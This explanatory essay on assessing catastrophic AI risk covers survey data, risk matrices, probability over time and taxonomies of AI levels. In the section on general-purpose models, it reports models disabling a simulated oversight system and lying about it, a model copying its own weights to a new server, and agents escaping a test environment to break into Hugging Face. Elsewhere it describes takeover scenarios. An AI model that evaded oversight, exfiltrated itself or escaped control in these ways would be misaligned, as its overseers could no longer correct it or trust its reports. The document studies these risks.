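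Compared with the control group, people who had read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June difference could be due to chance.

One result did point towards distraction. In May, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual standard (an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against 0.05). In the larger June experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from zero. Judging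 by the published p-value, the plausible range for this effect is from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely.

Every group was more worried about immediate harms than existential ones when asked about capability and likelihood. But the June participants rated the two kinds about the same for impact, which is surprising if existential harms could end humanity. A ten-point scale may be too limited to show how much worse that would be than other serious harms.

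These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't drive out people's concern about bias or lost jobs, but they can't show what years of coverage would do. They also measured worry, which people don't have to ration. Someone can rate both kinds of harm at nine out of ten, but a foundation can't give the same million dollars to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential policy agendas can push documented harms out of view.

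Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public pressure for AI governance. Based partly on a test of messages with 1,063 people, they say concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

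### What "near" and "long" run together

Prunkl and Whittlestone found that researchers use "near-term" and "long-term" to distinguish issues in four ways: by *capabilities* (whether the AI exists today or is much more advanced), *impacts* (whether the effects come soon or far in the future), *certainty* (how well anyone understands the problem), and *extremity* (how large the harm could be). One guide they quote defines near-term issues as those society is dealing with today, and long-term issues as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. Because the first definition depends on date and the second on capability, an issue can easily meet both or neither.

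The four don't always go together. A crude program that scores loan applicants is current technology, but if it keeps families from owning homes, their grandchildren may be poorer. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect cases where today's AI has effects that last for generations, because such cases belong to neither camp. They also see a gap in the middle, which covers the next five to ten years and systems better than today's but well short of AGI.

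Separating the four also shows what people disagree about. In 2016 Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now. Others disagree about values, such as whether we owe more to people alive today than to future generations, which probability estimates can't settle.

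A risk assessment needs to split the impacts dimension further, because "long-term" can describe when a harm starts, how long it lasts or whether anyone can undo it. These examples are invented.

| Harm | When it could start | How long it lasts | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's AI scheduling system fails | Now | A day | Yes |
| A benefits office's program wrongly demands repayments | Now | Years | Partly, through refunds |
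| An AI agent leaks a million people's genetic data | Now | Their lifetimes and their children's | No |
| An AI system running a country's power grid fails | Perhaps the 2040s | A week | Yes, apart from any deaths |
| An AI system takes control and wipes out humanity | Unknown | Permanently | No |

A five-year assessment could properly include the genetic data leak, since it could happen within five years. But the assessor would have to decide how much of the later damage to count. If the leak comes at the end of the fourth year and then costs its victims $10 million a year for twenty years, only $10 million of the $200 million falls inside the period. The assessor can avoid this undercount by applying the five-year limit only to when the event happens and counting its consequences for as long as they last.

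### Two paths to catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the assumption that present harms and existential ones are separate subjects. The *decisive* hypothesis, which is the usual one, is that catastrophe happens abruptly. A superintelligent system pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival, gains resources and control in order to achieve it, and becomes harder to stop as it does so. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

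Kasirzadeh illustrates the second path with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break in through household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Civilisation survives these harms, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

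Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack on that scale has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that a healthy society has a 1% chance of never recovering from it, while a weakened society has a 20% chance. Weakening the society raises the yearly chance of permanent collapse from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, a twentyfold increase, even though the attack is no more likely. An assessor who looked only at the attack would miss this increase, as might one who scored manipulation, surveillance and unemployment separately and rated each as bad but survivable. OpenAI's framework would also have trouble with this path, since it tracks only abilities whose harm is instantaneous or irremediable, and most of these disruptions are neither when they begin.

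Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that soon affected everyone. That shows a collapse could spread, but not that recovery would be impossible, and most economies recovered from the pandemic. She also grants that the path is complex and hard to predict, and proposes simulations and monitoring for warning signs. She describes one way present harms could lead to catastrophe, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that existing AI may make other existential risks worse, and it also left the likelihoods to later research.

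If both paths are possible, they need different precautions. For the decisive path, Kasirzadeh suggests central controls on advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons. For the accumulative path, she suggests separate bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that build up across banks.

### How the period changes the number

If the yearly chance of some event is p, and it stays the same whatever happened in earlier years, the chance of at least one such event in n years is

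1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once is 4.9% over five years and 39.5% over fifty. Two people who agree about the danger could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of eight because they chose different periods.

A constant rate is a reasonable assumption for earthquakes, but a doubtful one for AI, because the models, their users and the safeguards all keep changing. The rate might jump if AGI arrives, at a date on which forecasters disagree widely. Or the danger might lie mainly in a few years of transition and then fade. All four assumptions in this table give the same 1% for the first year:

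| What happens to the yearly chance | Within five years | Within fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| It halves every year | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| It rises by one point a year to 5% and stays there | 14.2% | 91.5% |
| It is constant, but equally likely to be 0% or 2% | 4.8% | 31.8% |

These cases are indistinguishable in an assessment that covers only the next twelve months. The first three clearly differ by the fifth year, and by the fiftieth the assumed trend matters far more than the starting estimate. In the last row, the true rate is constant, but the assessor doesn't know it. Each year without a catastrophe is then some evidence for the lower rate, so the total grows more slowly than the formula predicts. Anyone who states a fifty-year probability for AI should therefore also state how they expect the yearly chance to change.

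### Acute and chronic risks in Britain

The British government deals with the difference in timing by publishing two assessments. One of them, the National Risk Register, covers *acute* risks. The Cabinet Office's *Climate Change* (2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes these as discrete events that would require an emergency response and are likely to occur over the next two to five years. The register gives a reasonable worst case for each. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a confidential assessment, lists each risk's likelihood and potential impact.

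*Chronic* risks are longer-term problems and trends. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) was the first to assess them separately, and identifies 26 under seven themes, including technology and cybersecurity. It is meant to be used with the register, because chronic risks can change the likelihood and impact of the emergencies listed there. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative path, slow damage similarly makes a sudden shock more dangerous.

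Under this division, an AI-assisted attack that shuts down hospitals next year would be acute, and a growing dependence on two or three AI suppliers would be chronic. An accident that only the AI systems of the 2040s could cause is harder to place. It would be sudden, like the events in the register, but too distant for the register's two-to-five-year window. Unless officials decided to put it in the chronic analysis, it might be left out of both.

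### Putting both kinds of risk through ordinary analysis

Sætra and Danaher propose that the two camps treat their dispute as a problem in risk management, where organisations routinely handle very different risks at once. They would place every AI risk in one matrix by likelihood and impact. In their tentative example, human extinction through runaway AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact. Bias and discrimination are almost certain but have a lower impact, and so does environmental damage from data centres.

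They borrow two principles from the Institute of Risk Management, a professional body. *Proportionality* means that the effort spent on a risk should match its size. *Alignment* means considering the risks together, so that measures against one fit with measures against the others. Their example is a chemicals company that might spill waste tomorrow and might also lose its business model as the economy moves away from carbon. Two executives could each raise one of these problems, and a competent board would plan for both.

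Recognising a risk does not commit anyone to acting on it. A critic of the extinction statement could accept that the risk belongs in the matrix and still argue for tolerating it for now. Sætra and Danaher think this would give the camps something definite to debate, such as whether regulators have too little attention to cover both near-term and long-term risks.

The proposal has two technical weaknesses. Sætra and Danaher's example combines frequent, mild risks with rare, severe ones, and Cox found that matrices can rank this combination badly. A matrix also has no axis for time, so "low likelihood" could refer to the next five years or the next century.

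Some critics would refuse to take part because they regard the choice of which risks to discuss as political and believe that even rating the risk of extinction gives it undeserved legitimacy. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, for example, link the concern with existential risk to an ideology with roots in eugenics. Sætra and Danaher concede that a shared matrix is unlikely to persuade people with this view, although the two sides might still support the same audits of algorithms or limits on military AI.

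### The Delphi survey

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has since done something close to what Sætra and Danaher proposed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the severity of 24 risks over the same five-year period, using a single scale. The risks range from discrimination and toxic content to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The list comes from an earlier project that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks.

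The experts came from 37 countries, though 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. To qualify, they needed at least two years of relevant work experience or three substantial pieces of research. The researchers invited some of them and found others through colleagues' recommendations, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Each expert rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

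The survey used the Delphi method, in three rounds between September and November 2025. In the first round, the experts gave ratings and, if they wished, their reasons. In the second and third, they saw how the whole panel had answered, read other people's anonymous reasons, and could change their own ratings. This lets people learn from each other without deferring to the most senior person. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

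For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely each level was by September 2030. The scale describes every level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No effect, or slight irregularities |
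| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |

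The experts did this twice. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations keep up their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make sensible, cost-effective efforts. Under business as usual, the panel's average chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five with the highest average severity:

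| Risk | Experts who claimed to know it | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

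Mitigations lowered the estimates for every risk, but none fell below 5%. The estimate for AI pursuing its own goals fell from about 17% to 9%. Five risks stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. These five include concerns from both camps, since weapons worry one side, and lost jobs and damage to the environment worry the other.

These comparisons are rough because different people rated different risks. The 34 people who rated environmental harm specialized in it, so they may have been more worried about it than the rest of the panel would have been. When everyone chose up to three main concerns from the full list, the order changed. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth, compared with twentieth by severity.

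### What the survey counted as a catastrophe

The headline figure covers large financial losses as well as mass death, which makes it easy to misread. A million deaths would qualify, but so would a loss of $100 billion, roughly 0.1% of the world's yearly output, even if nobody died. The scale's description of this level of financial loss begins with "economic collapse", which suggests something far bigger. An expert who went by the description was therefore estimating the chance of a different event from one who went by the dollar amount.

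The $100 billion in losses may also build up gradually, because the scale doesn't tie them to one event. An expert could count a single crash or add up $20 billion a year in fraud. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial because some risks already do more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion now doesn't fit any level.

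The scale also compares money with lives inconsistently. The top of the substantial level pairs 99 casualties with $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty, while the bottom of the catastrophic level pairs a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

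Other definitions would classify the same events differently. For example, an attack that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but fall far short of the survey's threshold for a catastrophe. A loss of exactly $100 billion would meet the survey's threshold but probably not OpenAI's, which is hundreds of billions.

Some items on the list are conditions that make harm more likely, rather than harms themselves. For example, a race between developers may lead a company to release an unsafe model, which someone then uses to build a weapon and kill people. An expert could reasonably count those deaths under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities or weapons, so different experts may have counted the same imagined disaster under all three. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 figures into a probability that at least one catastrophe happens.

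### How well calibrated are the estimates?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Nobody can yet check this for the panel, and the outcomes by September 2030 will not settle it, because a risk with a true 10% chance of causing a catastrophe will usually not cause one. Less severe outcomes, such as a $50 million loss, would be a better test because they happen much more often, and researchers could start comparing them with the panel's estimates now.

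Saeri and colleagues give several reasons to suspect the estimates are too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Finally, the panelists rated only their own fields, where their concern may be greatest.

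The way the panel answered may also have pushed the figures up. Even with mitigations, the panel gave at least a 5% chance of catastrophe to unequal performance across groups, which includes software that works less well for some people than for others. That may reflect a considered judgement about oppression on a global scale, or it may reflect reluctance to leave a box empty when sharing 100 points among five. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 has to enter zero or a tiny fraction of a point. Averaging adds to the effect. If nine experts say 2% and the tenth says 90%, the average is nearly 11%. In the survey, the experts disagreed most about how many points to give to catastrophe.

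The intervals in the results table do not correct for any of this. They show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so even the count of 18 is uncertain. Saeri and colleagues describe the 10% line as a convenient point of comparison and say that small changes in the wording of the scale could move a risk across it.

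Forecasting tournaments have produced lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but one of them defined a catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths. The panel's estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is at least sixty times higher, and no one knows how much of the difference comes from the definition and how much from who was asked. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, which would allow a true figure of 2% where the panel said 20%.

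Saeri and colleagues also write that many safety frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. For deaths, that conclusion holds even if the panel greatly overestimated the risk. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. If the panel's estimate were a thousand times too high, the chance would still be about 1 in 50,000 a year, while the regulators in Koessler and colleagues' survey accept at most 1 in a million for an accident that kills only 1,000 people. The conclusion is much weaker for financial losses, because those limits cover deaths and not how often a society should accept a loss of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues' survey doesn't record whether each expert had deaths or financial losses in mind.

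The survey didn't specify what the pragmatic mitigation measures were, so one expert may have imagined mandatory testing and another a few voluntary promises. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore doesn't measure the effect of any particular policy, and a government couldn't use it to decide whether a law is worth its cost.

The panel's estimates cover the five years to September 2030, and were made before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before GPT-6 Astra existed. If the 21.5% risk stayed the same in every five-year period, the chance of catastrophe within fifty years would be 91%, but the panel made no such forecast. Saeri and colleagues chose five years so that experts could rely on trends they could already see, and they note that people may find it easier to imagine a catastrophic attack than a catastrophe that develops gradually. The collapse that Kasirzadeh sets in 2040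 is too late to count in their survey, though some of the damage leading up to it might count.

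## Catastrophes sorted by the level of the AI: narrow, general, superintelligent

The MIT survey listed software that works less well for some groups alongside AI systems that pursue their own goals. Very different kinds of AI cause these harms, so an assessment can also sort catastrophes by what the AI can do. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts several dozen scenarios this way. It counts only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, which excludes harms such as a fatal accident with a self-driving car.

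Turchin and Denkenberger's table has a row for each level of AI and a column for who or what acts. The actors include people who make a mistake, people who want to kill, people who gamble for profit, the AI itself, and several parties in a race. Some scenarios have no actor. Turchin and Denkenberger expect AI to gain power steadily, so the row gives a rough idea of how long there is to prepare. The column shows where to aim prevention. Better engineering might prevent a programmer's mistake, but preventing an arms race requires rules that bind every competitor.

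In this scheme, *narrow* AI is good at particular tasks such as playing games or driving. *Young* AI is more able than most people but not yet superintelligent, and it has begun to improve itself. *Mature* AI has taken control of the Earth.

| Level | One scenario | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Someone releases a computer virus that writes convincing emails, adapts to many kinds of machine, and shuts down power, transport and food production | Antivirus software, and switching off the most vulnerable systems |
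| Young | An AI that has escaped its developers provokes a nuclear war to stop them and its rivals | Keeping it confined, since it can do much less before it escapes |
| Mature | An AI that runs the world crashes because of a software fault, and everything it controls stops | A recovery mode, or a less centralised design |

Turchin and Denkenberger think a virus that hit only one kind of target would not cause extinction. Extinction would take many viruses at once, or one that could get into almost every computer. They doubt that methods for controlling superintelligence would help here, because narrow AI depends mainly on people, and giving the software better goals would not stop the person who releases it.

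A young AI may have little time to act, since its owners may switch it off and another team's AI may overtake it. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that about 100 teams are trying to build AGI and will succeed at evenly spaced times within two years, which would put the first about seven days ahead of the second. The first AI would therefore probably choose quick and brutal methods. At this stage, an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would behave almost exactly like a benevolent one, because each has to survive before it can do anything else. A developer who had checked only the system's final goals could therefore miss the danger. The lead depends heavily on the number of teams, though, and would be about ten weeks with ten serious teams instead of 100.

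Good goals don't protect a mature AI from crashing either. Spreading its functions over many separate systems would make a total failure less likely, but Turchin and Denkenberger think it would make wars between AIs more likely.

Turchin and Denkenberger are right that no single safeguard covers all three levels. But the order of the rows depends on a forecast that AI will gain power until it can improve itself, then quickly outgrow everything else. Today's language models don't fit this order well. They do too many things to be narrow, yet in early 2026, as Bengio and colleagues note, the leading ones still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. The levels combine how many things a system can do, how well it does them, whether it can improve itself and how much it controls, and a real system can be high on one of these and low on another.

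### Breadth and skill on separate scales

*Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, uses a grid called "Levels of AGI" to rate AI systems separately on *generality*, the range of tasks a system can do, and *performance*, how well it does them compared with people who have the relevant skill. The examples below date from 2023.

| Performance | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
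|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None; this would be superintelligence |

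AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists, but it does nothing else. A single scale from weak to strong would have to place it either above or below ChatGPT, and either placement would be misleading.

Morris and colleagues also connect the grid with risk. They expect narrow systems, and general ones below Expert level, to cause harm mostly through how people use them. An Expert general system would make fewer mistakes but could put many people out of work. They expect most worries about existential catastrophe to arise at the top two general levels, where a system might deceive the people who operate it. They grade autonomy separately, because a company could use the same model as a consultant that answers questions or as an agent that acts alone.

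A general system's level depends on how well it performs on *most* tasks, so the level can hide a dangerous ability. A model could reach the 99th percentile on 20 tasks out of 100, including several in virology, and the 40th percentile on the other 80. The grid would rate it as Emerging, the lowest level of AI, though it may be more dangerous than a model that is Competent at everything. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish a system's full mix of performance levels. They warn that a system might be dangerous if it became good at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

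The boundaries of the grid are also uncertain, so two careful assessors could give the same model different levels. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in several steps, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or their tests, which leaves much of the discretion to the laboratory that wrote the grid. Google DeepMind's own follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), acknowledges that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance.

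### Narrow tools that could contribute to a catastrophe

A superhuman chess program is harmless because little depends on the outcome of a chess game, but other narrow systems work in fields where a single misuse could kill a great many people. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* (Smith, Rose and colleagues) describes AI-enabled biological tools as "narrow but highly capable". Developers train these tools on biological data, and scientists use them for work such as drug discovery. Some of the same abilities could help a malicious user make a pathogen more dangerous, even if the tool has no goals of its own and no general intelligence.

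In September 2025, the research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a risk index of 57 leading AI biological tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools were rated red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they should be assessed case by case. The index doesn't cover tools released later, so RAND is building an observatory that will rate new ones as they appear.

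A red rating describes the hazard a tool poses through its dangerous abilities and potential for misuse. It doesn't estimate the probability that someone will use the tool to cause an epidemic.

Some reviews have found the present danger limited. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk, though it also found the research immature and often speculative. According to *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, biological models have a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. These limits make a catastrophe less likely but not less severe, and a better model could remove them. In August 2026, another RAND report called AI-enabled bioweapons a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk and proposed nine strategies against them, according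 to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

AI-enabled biological tools support Turchin and Denkenberger's claim that different levels of AI need different safeguards. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* explains that a rule based on the computing power used in training may miss the dangerous ones. Voluntary agreements between developers are also less likely to work for these tools than for the leading language models, because many research groups in many countries build the tools, while only a handful of companies build the models.

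Sorting by level becomes harder when someone connects a general-purpose agent to a narrow tool. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that the combination may pose greater risks than either does alone. The agent can choose a tool, operate it and interpret the output for an untrained user, and it may help experts attempt more than they could before. Recent experiments suggest that agents may also bypass or disable the tools' built-in safeguards.

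Suppose that 1,000 people have the skill to use a tool and that one person in a million would misuse it. The expected number of malicious users is 0.001. If an agent enables 100,000 people to use the tool, that number rises to 0.1, a hundredfold increase, even though the tool is the same. An assessor who rated the tool and the agent separately would miss this increase, which is why the Frontier Model Forum wants developers to test them together.

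### The evidence at each level

Narrow systems have a record of failures. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss the 2018 death of a pedestrian struck by one of Uber's self-driving cars. The software was not good enough at recognising pedestrians, and the safety driver was not watching the road. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. One large sell order set off selling by trading algorithms, and American shares lost almost $1 trillion and rebounded in less than half an hour.

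Such records help with assessing frequent accidents, but they contain no catastrophe of the kind Turchin and Denkenberger mean. Chin's precedent for biological attacks is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, infected 17 others and involved no modern AI. An assessor therefore has to model the risk of an engineered pandemic instead of calculating it from past incidents, as is possible with car crashes per million miles.

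For general-purpose models, the evidence comes from tests and incidents. Bengio and colleagues argue that the risk of losing control of an AI depends on its abilities, its harmful tendencies and its opportunities. Experimenters have found early signs of the first two. When they told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. In another experiment, a model copied what it had been led to treat as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server.

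These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen outside the laboratory. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The incident was far from a permanent loss of control, but it provided evidence about all three conditions that laboratory tests had not.

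Nobody can test a superintelligence, so the case for worrying about one rests on argument and extrapolation. Chin traces it to two ideas. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make an AI kind. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, help with almost any final goal. If both are true, a superintelligence might seek power whether its task was to cure a disease or make paperclips.

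We cannot infer from either thesis how likely developers are to give a system a dangerous goal, or how likely their safeguards are to fail. Chin notes that the arguments usually leave out the physical steps to catastrophe, and takes the steps for the takeover scenario from a work of fiction. Some of the sceptics whom Bengio and colleagues cite think AI will never have the necessary abilities, while others expect monitoring to catch the dangerous behaviour in time. The length of task that agents can complete has doubled about every seven months on average since 2019, which is evidence against a permanent barrier close to today's level of ability, but much weaker evidence about how a system would behave at a level that none has reached.

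### Is a probability for superintelligence meaningless?

One can argue that any such number is meaningless, because there are no past cases to count and no theory of how such a system would behave on which to base a calculation. Nobody could check an estimate of extinction afterwards, since survival is consistent with almost any probability below 100%. A figure such as 7% also looks like a measurement, so readers may trust it more than "I don't know". On this view, an honest assessor describes the scenario without giving a probability.

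Somebody still has to decide what to do about a risk that an assessment leaves out, and leaving it out of the total has the same effect as entering zero. Suppose a government turns down a $10 million programme that would halve the chance of a $1 trillion loss. If it weighs only expected losses and accepts that the programme would work, it is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 1 in 50,000. It may have other reasons to refuse, such as doubts about the programme, but it can then state them for others to examine.

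Even people who avoid numbers judge likelihood. Turchin and Denkenberger leave the probabilities of their scenarios to later work, but they expect the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when AI gains global power, and they consider a late crash of a mature AI unlikely. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) treats even a takeover that kills everyone as a subject for risk analysis.

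The sceptics' argument is a good reason not to publish a single precise figure, but a weak reason to publish no estimate at all. The assessment can give a range, such as 0.1% to 20%, and explain why it is so wide. It should also keep this range separate from estimates based on accident records, because adding the two would make the total look better supported than it is.

### Conditioning on arrival

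Some of the uncertainty concerns whether AGI will arrive during the assessment period at all. An assessor can separate this from the question of what would happen if it did:

chance of harm from AGI = chance that AGI arrives × chance of harm if it arrives

If there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives within the period and a 10% chance of harm if it does, AGI contributes 3 percentage points to the total risk. The 70% chance that AGI does not arrive also adds risk, because less advanced AI can do harm. If the chance of the same harm without AGI is 1%, this adds 0.7 points, for a total of 3.7%.

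The second factor has to allow for the delay between arrival and harm. If the period is ten years, the 30% is spread evenly over it, and any harm would come three years after arrival, then only arrivals in the first seven years could lead to harm within the period. The contribution within the period therefore falls from 3 points to 2.1. An assessor who also counts later harm should say so.

The danger may also depend on when AGI arrives. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it arrives in the first five years, before anyone is ready, and a 20% chance that it arrives in the next five. If the chance of harm is 20% for an early arrival and 5% for a later one, the total risk is 3%, and 2 of those 3 percentage points come from the early arrival. Using the average 10% chance of harm for both periods would hide the effect of having more time to prepare.

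Forecasts leave the first factor very wide. A 2017 survey that Turchin and Denkenberger use gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, while about a tenth of the researchers expected it as early as 2023. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still considered three paths to 2030 plausible: progress could slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. They describe these as paths for AI's abilities in general and not as dates for AGI. An assessor might translate them into arrival chances of 5%, 30% and 80%. Combined with three invented chances of harm, these figures give very different contributions, in percentage points:

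| Chance of arrival | 1% chance of harm if it arrives | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 3 | 15 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 8 | 40 |

The largest result is 800 times the smallest. Two people who both say "3%" may also disagree about both the chance that AGI comes soon and the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does, since 6% × 50% and 60% × 5% give the same answer. The first person should be most interested in making AGI safe if it comes, and the second may want to know why the first thinks it so unlikely to come soon.

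Some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive is about what counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues cite Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A stricter definition, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of thinking, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. These scores measure ability, not the chance of AGI arriving. OpenAI's Sam Altman, in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, doubted that people would agree even on the year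 AGI arrived.

Both factors must therefore refer to the same event. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of arrival using a definition that is easy to meet, and another gives a 10% chance of harm while thinking of superintelligence. An assessor who multiplies the two gets 8%, a figure neither forecaster believes. Defining the event by what the system can do, such as running a company for a year without help, would avoid much of the confusion.

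### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin describes catastrophic risks using seven questions about how the harm comes about, rather than sorting them by the AI's level. Each answer points to measures that might help.

| Dimension | Question | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to do harm? | Identity checks against misuse; failure analysis for accidents |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful? | Tests of dangerous abilities; more trustworthy systems |
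| Entity | Do people, AI systems or both cause the harm? | Ways to see what AI agents are doing |
| Polarity | Is there one agent, or do several interact? | Maps of how agents interact |
| Linearity | Is there a direct chain of events, or do feedback and cascades matter? | Ordinary risk techniques for chains; system-theoretic process analysis for cascades |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved, or spread to outsiders? | Impact assessments |
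| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | Evaluation in real use |

This works well for harms that have little to do with an AI's ability. Chin includes climate damage from data centres, where the hazard is energy use, and a war that grows out of a race between countries to develop AI. The slow loss of human control arises from interactions among many systems and people, with no single event setting it off. An assessor who asked only how capable the AI was could miss all three.

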